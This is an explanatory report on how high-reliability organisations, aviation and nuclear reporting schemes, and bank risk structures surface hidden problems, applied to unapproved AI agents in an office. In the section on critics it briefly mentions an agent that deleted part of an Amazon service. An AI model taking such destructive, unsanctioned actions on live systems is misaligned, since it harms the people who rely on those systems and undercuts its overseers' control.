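*Reluctance to simplify* means distrusting the category something has been put in. The crew's leader, Mike Powell, rated the burn's complexity on a scale that scored a difficult feature 3 when it should have scored 5. Somebody had posted the wrong scale online, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. Powell followed it correctly and got a rating of low to moderate. The right scale would have given moderate to high, and he was not qualified to run a high-complexity burn. The mistake stayed hidden because the form was complete and the number looked normal. A firm could make a similar mistake by listing software as a "chatbot" after its maker has turned it into an agent.

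People with *sensitivity to operations* watch the work as it happens instead of relying on the plan. The planners at Bandelier finished their ratings weeks before the burn, and nobody revised them on the day, probably because policy did not require it. In the insurance company, a manager with this habit would sit with the analyst on a Monday morning and see where the claims figures come from.

*Commitment to resilience* mainly means containing trouble after it starts, but it also helps organisations discover unofficial practice. Many of a carrier's officers can do several jobs besides their own so they can take over in an emergency. This also lets them recognise when a colleague is doing one of those jobs wrongly, whereas nobody else can tell that a task has changed if only one person understands it.

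*Deference to expertise* means letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. At 3:00 in the morning Powell, who was on the mountain, asked for twenty fresh firefighters by 7:00. The dispatcher said he couldn't approve this and would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at 7:00. The crew arrived at 11:00, and the fire escaped two hours later. Powell had reported the problem promptly, but to somebody with no power to act on it.

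Weick and Sutcliffe picked out these lapses knowing how the fire ended. Crews elsewhere may have made the same ones on a calm day and come home safely, so the story illustrates the principles but doesn't show how often they prevent a disaster.

### How people stop seeing a deviation

Listening for departures from the routine works only while people remember what the routine was meant to be. Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* explains how they can forget. Hot gas escaping through a joint in a booster rocket caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings that sealed the joint.

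Engineers first found damage to the shuttle's O-rings after its second flight, in November 1981. They concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When later flights brought more damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. By 1985 they expected damage that would have alarmed them four years earlier. Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the rules because nothing has yet gone wrong.

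Engineers discussed the damage openly in official reviews and followed the procedure for accepting risks. This was Vaughan's main disagreement with the view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. The day before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against flying because of the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers reversed the advice. The senior officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection.

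The same process could happen with an office agent. Suppose the analyst's agent puts one claim in the wrong column in its second week. She corrects it and decides to glance over the total each Monday. A month later it makes three mistakes in a week. She corrects those too, and comes to consider a week with three mistakes or fewer a good one. If she hires an assistant, he will learn that standard.

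Scott Snook, a US Army officer, described a different process in his 2000 book *Friendly Fire*. On 14 April 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The written rules said that fighters should sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but the helicopter unit had long been routinely entering before the sweep. Its crews were also using a different radio frequency from the fighters and transmitting the wrong identification code.

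Snook called the cause practical drift, the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure. In his account, planners write rules for the worst case, when units must coordinate closely. On ordinary days the units hardly depend on one another, so the rules seem excessive and each unit adapts them to its own work. The adaptations are sensible and cause no harm until a day when the units do depend on one another and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

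At Challenger, the people closest to the problem could see the deviation and had talked themselves into accepting it, whereas over Iraq no single unit could see how far the others had drifted. An AI agent could cause drift in a firm too. For example, a claims team might let an agent guess missing dates because guesses are good enough for its weekly summary, while the finance department uses the same spreadsheet, assuming a person has checked every date.

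High-reliability organisations also drift from approved procedure. In Mech (2006), a US Navy magazine on aircraft maintenance, a maintainer who had forgotten something during a job warned readers that a procedure isn't right just because a whole squadron uses it. Another account in the same issue describes a wrench that went missing even though three people had looked at the tool pouch. Another contributor to Mech had to call back an aircraft in flight, with the contributor's own commander aboard, because a tool lost the day before had only just been reported missing.

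### Aviation: a report that the regulator never receives

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

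United knew about the near miss because it had just set up a programme that encouraged crews to report safety problems anonymously, according to an earlier issue of NASA's aviation safety newsletter. United then warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots outside the airline, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had received the information and didn't know what to do with it.

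*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* recounts that the board investigating the crash recommended a national system for reporting incidents. The FAA started one in May 1975 and ran it itself. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots were reporting their mistakes to the body that could punish them. Within a year the FAA had handed the job to NASA, which had experts on human error and no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

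According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may telephone the pilot for details. NASA then cuts off the strip that bears the pilot's name and the date, and sends it back as proof that the pilot reported. It deletes the identifying details from its own records and destroys the original. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can correct it, but has no authority to make them do so.

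The protection has two parts. A regulation bars the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from another source, such as air traffic controllers. In that case it can make a formal finding against the pilot, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
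- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware or should have become aware of it.

The returned strip supplies that proof, so a pilot who fears that someone noticed has a good reason to report quickly.

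The system received about 400 reports a month at first and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 NASA had collected more than 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts drew a definite response. Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews could misread in bad weather, and the FAA said it expected to correct charts that disagreed about which direction waiting aircraft should circle.

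It is harder to establish whether the system has prevented crashes, and NASA concedes that the accidents it prevented are "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but other things changed too. Soon after the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. The number of reports doesn't show how common a mistake is, because pilots choose what to report and some report mainly for the protection. But one report is enough to get a bad chart corrected, even if the pilot filed it out of self-interest.

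### Nuclear power: inspectors who go to the chief executive

The American nuclear industry made a similar discovery after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water to an overheating reactor. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had at first made the same mistake, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

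The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. They cooperated because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, hence the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Well-run companies therefore had a strong interest in how badly run competitors behaved.

INPO collects reports of unusual events from every plant and circulates the lessons. It also sends inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants. A team spends a couple of weeks on site, watching operators and mechanics work and comparing what they do with INPO's standards. The visiting staff do the same jobs at their own plants, so they can recognise a shortcut that local managers have stopped noticing. The team presents its findings in person to the chief executive of the company that owns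 the plant, and INPO rates the plant.

The public does not see the ratings, but the other chief executives do. Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed them how each company's plants had scored. An executive whose plant was near the bottom had to sit through this among people whose opinion mattered to him. The industry's insurer also takes the ratings into account, so a poor one costs the company money.

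INPO's access to chief executives helps only if they act on what it tells them. INPO knew what was wrong at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and complained about it for years, but it had little influence over the company until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, stepped in. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant shut after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then severely criticised the company's plan for fixing the problems, and the company's chief executive and president both left in 1988.

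In INPO's early years, the typical American reactor went from shutting itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 to roughly once a year by the early 1990s. This fits Rees's account but does not show how much INPO contributed, because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period and every company joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare with.

There have been serious misses. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier valve problem, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the steel lid of the reactor. Rust had been clogging air filters in the building for years, but staff had come to treat this warning sign as normal and simply changed the filters more often. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the regulator's had made them explain the rust. *Organizing for Reliability*, a collection of research on the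 subject, cites the Millstone plant in the 1990s as another case in which problems went unaddressed for too long.

### What the critics say

Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that good organisation can't prevent accidents in systems whose parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw and where trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to step in. In such systems, he argued, several small failures will sooner or later combine, and adding a rule or a backup for safety makes the system even harder to understand.

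In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested this against the supposedly excellent safety record of American nuclear weapons and found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, so a safety measure sent pilots running to aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, believing a war had started. Sagan also argued that military units had reasons to play down such incidents, so their superiors learned less from them than they should have.

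The Berkeley researchers replied that they had never claimed accidents were impossible. They had described what some organisations do to make accidents rare, which is compatible with Perrow's claim that a few will still happen. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld also argued that the five habits weaken the conditions Perrow described, because people who pay close attention understand more of a complicated system and can interrupt a chain of events. Sagan's point about concealment is harder to answer, and the carrier's rule on wrong settings supports it. Even an organisation that celebrates honesty about lost tools doesn't record most of its narrow escapes.

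Perrow's objection matters less for most office agents because their work can wait. If the analyst's spreadsheet arrives late, nothing fails. The objection matters more for agents that make payments or change live computer systems without a pause, like the one that deleted part of an Amazon service.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both camps. They object that the definition of a high-reliability organisation is too weak to exclude anybody. One early test was whether an organisation could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any chemical plant or airline would pass, including careless ones, because disasters are rare everywhere. They also object to treating reliability as if it were safety, because every part of a system can do exactly what its designers specified and the parts can still interact in a way that causes an accident. Similarly,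 the analyst's agent could run every Monday for a year without an error while sending claims data to a service the insurer has never assessed.

They add that deferring to local experts can be a problem because those experts can't always see the effects of a decision elsewhere. Each unit over northern Iraq knew its own job well. Deferring to people on the spot is safer when it lets them stop something, as on the flight deck, than when it lets them start something.

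The choice of cases is probably the most serious weakness. The Berkeley group chose organisations with excellent records and described what they did, without comparing them with similar organisations that had poor records. Organisations with many accidents might also have frank junior staff and constant radio chatter. Karlene Roberts, one of the original researchers, accepts in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units the group studied were not necessarily representative of the larger organisations they belonged to.

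Long-term figures don't settle the question. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia, but equipment explains some of the improvement, because carriers gained an angled deck, a better system of landing lights and radar control of approaches. Aircraft carriers, which inspired the theory, have also had bad years since. The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors* describes the Navy's investigations of several mishaps during the carrier Truman's 2024 and 2025 deployment. In one, an American ship shot down one of the Truman's own jets, and investigators found that people had not recognised or spoken up about concerns. In another, a jet and a tow tractor went overboard while the ship was dodging a missile, and investigators blamed poor communication between the bridge and the deck, together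 with a brake failure.

Rochlin and colleagues partly predicted this in 1987. They called the Navy a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit it was not ready, and reported that cutting two weeks from one carrier's training visibly raised the risks. The habits that reveal problems seem to need constant practice, and they compete with the job for time.

### What an ordinary firm could copy

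In a short article also called *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe recommend all five principles to ordinary companies. But none of the evidence above comes from an office, and two differences between offices and high-reliability organisations are likely to matter a lot.

Mistakes at sea are easy to notice. A missing tool leaves an empty space in the pouch, and a wrong engine setting has its effect within a minute. But if an AI agent leaves three claims out of a total, the spreadsheet looks like a correct one. Telling staff to watch for anything unusual will do little good unless someone sometimes works out the total by hand.

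The other is what the person who speaks up stands to lose. The sailor who reports a lost tool has already lost it, but the analyst who reports her agent will probably have it taken away. If it saves her two hours a week, she could spend about 90 more hours a year copying, and praise from the security team won't make up for that. She has much more reason to speak up if she can expect an approved tool that does the same job, or permission to keep hers with narrower access.

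Aviation's terms would not protect her either, as the table shows.

| Condition for avoiding a penalty | A pilot who misreads an instruction | The analyst with her agent |
|---|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | Yes | Doubtful: she installed it on purpose, though she may not have known the rule |
| No crime, accident or incompetence | Usually | Usually, unless data has leaked |
| No finding in the past five years | Usually | Usually |
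| Reported within ten days | Easy, since the event has a date | No, if it has run for months and she should have known the rule |

A firm that copied the scheme word for word would exclude most of the people it wanted to hear from. To include them, the firm's version would have to cover deliberate but well-meant use, and tools that have been running for a long time. Some firms now try this through temporary amnesties.

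NASA's independence is also difficult to reproduce, because the employer writes the rules, receives the reports and decides on promotions. A hotline run by an outside company can separate some of those roles, but removing names from reports may not keep the reporters anonymous. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, and reports of misread altitudes look much alike. If a firm receives four reports in a month, and one describes an agent that compiles claims figures on Mondays, the firm can tell which analyst sent it. An industry body that collected reports from hundreds of firms could protect anonymity better. It could also pass on the kind of warning that failed to reach the TWA crew, for example that a popular connector exposes more of a mailbox than its users expect. NASA notes that people working in cybersecurity have already built their own reporting systems.

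INPO's method looks easier to borrow because it doesn't depend on anyone confessing. A person from another department who does similar work could spend a day with the claims team and ask to see how each regular report gets made. New employees could do something similar after their first month, before they stop noticing the team's shortcuts. Both methods take staff time, and both work better when the observer has no role in discipline. They would miss an agent that runs at night on a personal laptop, unless the observer asked who made a spreadsheet that was ready before the workday started.

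## Which reporting lines to the top have closed such gaps?

Reporting an unapproved agent does little good if the person who hears the report benefits from the agent or has no power over it. Firms have tried to change who hears bad news by separating the people who take risks from the people who record them, giving risk officers a direct line to the board, and opening hotlines that bypass managers.

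For each attempt, we need to know what the people at the top couldn't see, who began reporting to whom, what happened next, and what else changed at the same time. The last question is the hardest, because firms usually change their reporting lines after a disaster, when they are changing many other things too.

### Barings: a warning that went to the wrong people

Trading firms normally split their work between a front office, which makes trades, and a back office, which confirms them with the other side, moves the money and records the gains and losses. This means a trader who wants to hide a loss needs somebody else's help. Nick Leeson ran both offices at the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. According to The Independent, he falsified the books so that nobody in London knew what he was losing.

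Nick Leeson's losses at Barings were moderate in 1993 but had passed £200 million by the end of 1994. The bank could still have survived if somebody had found them then. Over the next two months they grew out of control, and administrators took over on 26 February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

Pirani's *Barings Bank Fraud*, a case study by a seller of risk software, describes an internal audit seven months earlier, in July 1994. The auditors found no unauthorised trades but warned that Leeson was doing both jobs. Managers ignored the warning. Leeson's small office was reporting very large profits, which gave them a reason not to look harder.

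It was also unclear who was responsible for Leeson. Barings had a matrix structure, in which staff answer to more than one manager, and several managers told the official inquiry they were confused about who was responsible for the Singapore business (Human Factors 101, *Barings Bank*). The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) concluded that "no one in management accepts responsibility" for Leeson's activities between October 1993 and the start of 1995. Opening a debate on the report, Lord Eatwell listed "a total management failure" among the causes it gave for the collapse (Hansard, 1995).

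The Barings case shows that discovering a problem isn't enough. The bank changed nothing in time, so the case can't show that a different reporting line would have saved it. The insurance analyst is honest, but her position is similar to Leeson's because her agent produces the claims totals and only she checks them. If an auditor mentions this to a manager who likes getting the spreadsheet early, the finding may go no further.

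### Risk officers with rank and pay

After Barings and other scandals, many banks appointed a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the whole bank. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 then tested these banks at the same time, and researchers could compare them because listed banks publish a lot about their senior staff.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected this information by hand for 72 large American banking groups from 1994 to 2009. They combined six facts about each bank into an index:

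- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits during it. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between banks) had about 11% lower tail risk.

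Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same step up the index went with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. For the average bank, that would mean shares falling 4.1% to 4.4% on a typical bad day instead of 4.7%. The larger estimate is more convincing because it comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which rules out permanent traits, such as a cautious tradition, as the explanation.

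A bank that has just had a scare may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year, which would make the promotion look like the cause of the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that this probably happens, but their further tests suggest it can't explain the whole result. They also found that the banks hit hardest by Russia's 1998 financial crisis didn't strengthen their risk functions more than other banks in the years that followed.

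Having a risk officer can't explain much of the difference between banks in the crisis. In 1994, 40% of the banks had one, but all did by 2008, on a broad definition that included some compliance and credit officers. The banks still differed in how senior the officer was and how active the risk committee was. In roughly 70% of cases, no independent director on the committee had worked in finance.

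The index doesn't include whom the risk officer reported to, so a well-paid officer who reports to the chief executive could score as highly as one who reports to the board.

### The board or the chief executive?

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined reporting lines at banks. Before the crisis, most banks without a risk officer had a head of risk who usually answered to the finance chief. The researchers expected a risk officer who answered to the chief executive to be weak too, because the chief executive wants growth and the officer may want less of it.

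One study compared the share returns of 85 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008, adjusting for size, capital, loans and other features. The average bank lost 26%. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did 24 percentage points better than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did 28 points worse. An otherwise average bank would therefore have lost about 2% if its risk officer reported to the board and 54% if the officer reported to the chief executive. Profits followed the same pattern.

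These effects are very large, but they come from very few banks. Of the 85 banks, only seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven did 70 points better than the others for some unrelated reason, it alone would raise the group's average by ten points. The researchers got similar results with a longer crisis period and other measures of performance, but every test relied on the same 13 banks. They acknowledge that they could not rule out that some other feature these banks shared explained the results. One of the three researchers worked in group risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so he had a professional stake in the importance of the job.

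Their less dramatic result on risk committees may be more useful. Banks with a separate risk committee had returns about 31 points lower than banks without one, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with a gain of about 5 points. On these figures, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year for the bank to come out ahead, and the average committee met about four times. A risk officer's seat on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns.

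Studies disagree on whether directors' expertise helps. In the larger sample of 372 banks that Aebi and colleagues used for some tests, those with more directors from finance had worse returns during the crisis. They suspect that boards pushed banks to please shareholders before the crisis by taking risks that later went wrong. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, cite their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less. A director who understands a risk may decide to take more of it, so expertise probably helps only when the board also wants to hear about problems.

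### Risk officers who came with more risk

American regulators tightened their rules in the early 2000s after a series of scandals, and many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. But *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that these banks then sharply increased their holdings of new and complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency).

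According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, the study covered the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to hold the riskiest kinds of derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps. They were no more likely to hold futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that risk managers, who had lost influence in the prosperous 1990s, won it back by promising to increase profits for a given amount of risk instead of only preventing losses. They kept this aim when banks promoted them, and complex derivatives seemed to serve it. The second is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take liberties afterwards. Once a bank had an officer in charge of risk, managers elsewhere may have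 felt that risk was no longer their concern.

The cause could also run the other way, since a bank that planned to trade more derivatives had good reason to hire a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk functions. This makes it harder to blame the officers for the whole increase, although it doesn't obviously explain why only the riskier derivatives grew. Canada is also hard to explain, because many banks there appointed risk officers before the crisis too, yet got into much less trouble.

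The moral-licensing explanation should worry any firm considering appointing a head of AI risk. The analyst's manager might stop asking how the claims figures are produced, assuming that someone more senior now handles such questions.

### When the law created the job

Banks that choose to appoint a strong risk officer may already be more careful than others, which makes the officer's effect hard to isolate. Rules that followed from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered a way around this problem by forcing some banks to act. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee that had an independent chair and met at least quarterly. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee.

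*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to create these roles with banks that already had them. It used difference-in-differences, which measures how much more one group changed than the other. For example, suppose the typical daily movement in share price fell from 3% to 2% at the banks forced to act, and from 3.2% to 1.9% at the others. Risk would have fallen by 0.3 points less at the banks forced to act, so the method would not attribute the improvement to the new roles.

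Share prices became less volatile across banks after 2010, with a slightly larger drop at those that already had a committee or risk officer. After adjustments, new committees had no detectable effect on risk. Appointing a risk officer was associated with an increase in risk equal to 23% of the typical bank's level, but only four banks had to appoint one, so this is weak evidence that officers do harm.

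The researchers also compared banks whose assets were just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. These banks should be much alike except for the rule, so a sudden difference in risk at the line would suggest that the committee had caused it. The researchers found no such difference.

A later version of the study extended the data to 2018 and used five measures of risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers' summary, reports the results of 120 statistical tests. The new roles were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the tests and significantly higher risk in 14%, with no significant effect in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce a few favourable results in that many tests.

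This is the best-designed of the bank studies, and it suggests that creating a post or committee is not enough. But the researchers say they can't judge what happens when a bank freely chooses to strengthen its oversight. They also couldn't tell from company filings whether the new officers reported directly to the committee, as the rules required, so some banks may have filled the post without giving its holder any power.

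Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Hines and Peters of financial firms that voluntarily set up committees between 1994 and 2008, which concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when its London investment office lost about $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012 (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012). A spreadsheet contributed to the loss.

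### A list of every model

Banks use thousands of models to turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Before 2011, a bank's leaders often had no full list of these models, and the people who built a model might be the only ones who had checked it. Unapproved AI agents pose a very similar problem.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They expected each bank to keep an inventory of its models, including those under development and those recently retired, with each model's purpose, its limits, the people responsible for it, and the dates of its last and next checks. The guidance covered models a bank bought as well as those its staff built, and a complicated spreadsheet could count as a model.

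The reporting line changed because people who neither built nor used a model now had to check it. Supervisors called this "effective challenge" and wrote that it depends on the checkers' incentives, competence and influence. A checker lacks the right incentive if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and lacks influence if the trading desk can ignore them.

It is hard to tell whether the guidance reduced losses, because it came out just after the crisis, when banks were also raising more capital and facing yearly stress tests. Nobody seems to have separated its effect from the effects of those changes. The guidance did give supervisors and directors a document to ask for.

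JPMorgan already had a model-review group when it took its loss, about a year after the guidance. According to the bank's 2013 report, the London office adopted a new model for estimating how much it could lose in a day. The reviewers approved the model, which ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula divided the change in an interest rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, the correct answer was 2 divided by 5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 2 divided by 10, or 20%. The mistake made markets look about half as volatile as they were, so the office appeared to be taking less risk than it was.

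The model was therefore on the list and had passed an independent check, but its arithmetic was still wrong. An inventory identifies which models to check, but someone still has to check them closely enough to find the errors. An approved agent could likewise have errors that go unnoticed if nobody has read its script.

On 17 April 2026 the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including one from 1997 on credit scoring. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk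 Management Guidance* (2026) uses the same figure.

The new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary. Other kinds of AI model remain covered. American banks' most developed system for listing and independently checking software therefore doesn't apply to agents, although banks can still use its method on them.

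### BP and Boeing

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. BP, which owned most of the well, had left safety largely to its business units, so specialists worried about a hazard often reported to managers responsible for cost and production.

That September BP announced a central safety and operational risk division whose head reported directly to the chief executive. The division placed its own staff inside the operating units, with authority to intervene in technical decisions. A safety specialist on a rig or at a refinery could now answer to someone other than its manager.

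BP's annual reports count the most serious leaks and spills, which the industry calls tier 1 process safety events. There were 74 in both 2010 and 2011, 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013. The delay before the drop is plausible, since a new division needs time to hire staff and learn what is wrong.

But BP was changing in many other ways. To pay for the disaster, it sold billions of dollars' worth of oil fields and refineries, including the Texas City refinery, where an explosion had killed 15 workers in 2005. A company with fewer plants will have fewer leaks. Late in 2010 it tied employees' bonuses for that quarter entirely to safety, which may have made people more careful but could have discouraged them from reporting small incidents. The figures fit the idea that the new reporting line helped, but they can't show how much.

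The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has written books on both BP disasters, argues that a company's structure produces its culture. He thinks that urging staff to care more about safety, as companies often do after an accident, has little effect while an engineer's boss still earns a bonus for finishing early. In his view, if the engineer answers to a senior engineer instead, and that line continues up to the chief executive, objecting becomes a normal part of the job and attitudes will follow. The opposite view is that a company adopts such a structure only after its leaders have changed their minds, so the structure is more a sign of the new culture than its cause.

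Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing then adopted roughly the structure Hopkins recommends, but a lot still went wrong afterwards. In 2019 the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. The company also set up a central product-safety organisation and had its engineers report to the chief engineer, who answered to the chief executive, instead of mainly to business-unit heads.

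The door plug blew out of a 737 in January 2024, more than four years after these changes. The following month, an expert panel that Congress had asked for reported to the Federal Aviation Administration on Boeing's safety culture. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees, and some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. The panel also judged that Boeing's new arrangement gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the engineers who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and by choosing whom to furlough first in a downturn.

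An engineer can formally report to the chief engineer while someone else influences the engineer's salary. A firm that asks its security staff to report unapproved agents in the sales department might check whether the head of sales has any say over the security team's budget.

Boeing's changes could still have prevented other accidents. The years after 2019 were also unusually bad for the company, which went through a long grounding of the 737 MAX, a pandemic and the loss of many experienced workers. A separate company, Spirit AeroSystems, built the fuselage. But the changes mostly affected engineers and executives, and the immediate failure happened on the factory floor, where nobody had recorded the removal of four bolts.

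### Hotlines that go round the manager

A whistleblowing hotline is a cheaper way to change the reporting route. Employees can report a problem by phone or online without telling their managers, and the report goes to compliance staff or, for serious matters, to a board committee. Since 2002, US law has required the audit committees of listed companies to provide a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns about accounting.

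Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms that received more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline company that supplied the data, the researchers reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of internal whistleblowing systems was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlements.

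A firm that would otherwise pay $10 million in settlements would save about $2 million. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, adds that the published study found the same pattern for government fines.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) explains that frequent reports are a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. Many firms take the opposite view. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that executives often set a goal of zero reports, which is easy to reach if employees don't know the hotline exists or don't feel comfortable using it.

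The study can't prove that the hotline itself prevents lawsuits. Firms with busier hotlines were also more profitable and had been in business longer, and well-run firms might have both employees who speak up and fewer legal problems. The company that supplied the data also sells the product. Even so, the sample is far larger than in any of the bank studies, and the result agrees with findings from nursing units and aviation, where frequent reporting is often a sign of a healthy organization.

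The hotline may be a poor fit for the analyst's agent. Most people use hotlines to report other people's misconduct, such as theft or harassment, but she would be reporting herself. A colleague could report her, but several colleagues probably like the agent. The hotline may work better for an agent that does visible harm, such as one that sends customers the wrong letters.

### Security chiefs and the problem of counting

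The chief information security officer often answers to the chief information officer, who runs the IT department. This can be awkward, because warning about a risky project may delay something the boss has promised to deliver. In a 2014 survey by the consultancy PwC, organisations whose security chief answered to the chief information officer reported 46% higher financial losses from security incidents than those whose security chief answered to the chief executive.

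The losses were the respondents' own estimates, and the two kinds of organisation may have differed in size or industry. The larger problem is that a firm can only count losses from incidents it has found. A security chief with a weak position may miss incidents and so understate the firm's losses, which means the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

In a 2016 paper, Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young compared firms with and without a technology committee on the board, using breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. Firms with a committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. The link came mainly from new committees and weakened as they became established.

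A committee is unlikely to make a firm a bigger target for hackers. Some firms probably set one up because they were already having trouble, and others began to find breaches they would once have missed. Suppose a firm has ten breaches a year and discovers three. After a new committee pays for better monitoring, the firm has eight breaches and discovers six. The number of known breaches has doubled even though security has improved.

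A firm's first proper search for unapproved agents may sharply increase both the number found and the average time to discovery, because it turns up agents that have been running for a year or more. A board that judges its new security chief on these figures after six months could easily conclude that things are getting worse.

One way to avoid this is to test the search itself. The security team could ask a few volunteers in different departments to install a harmless agent on known dates, without telling the people who search for agents, and then record how many the searchers find and how long they take. Firms already run similar tests by sending staff fake phishing emails. The results would be comparable from year to year because the number of agents and their installation dates are known.

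### What the better cases had in common

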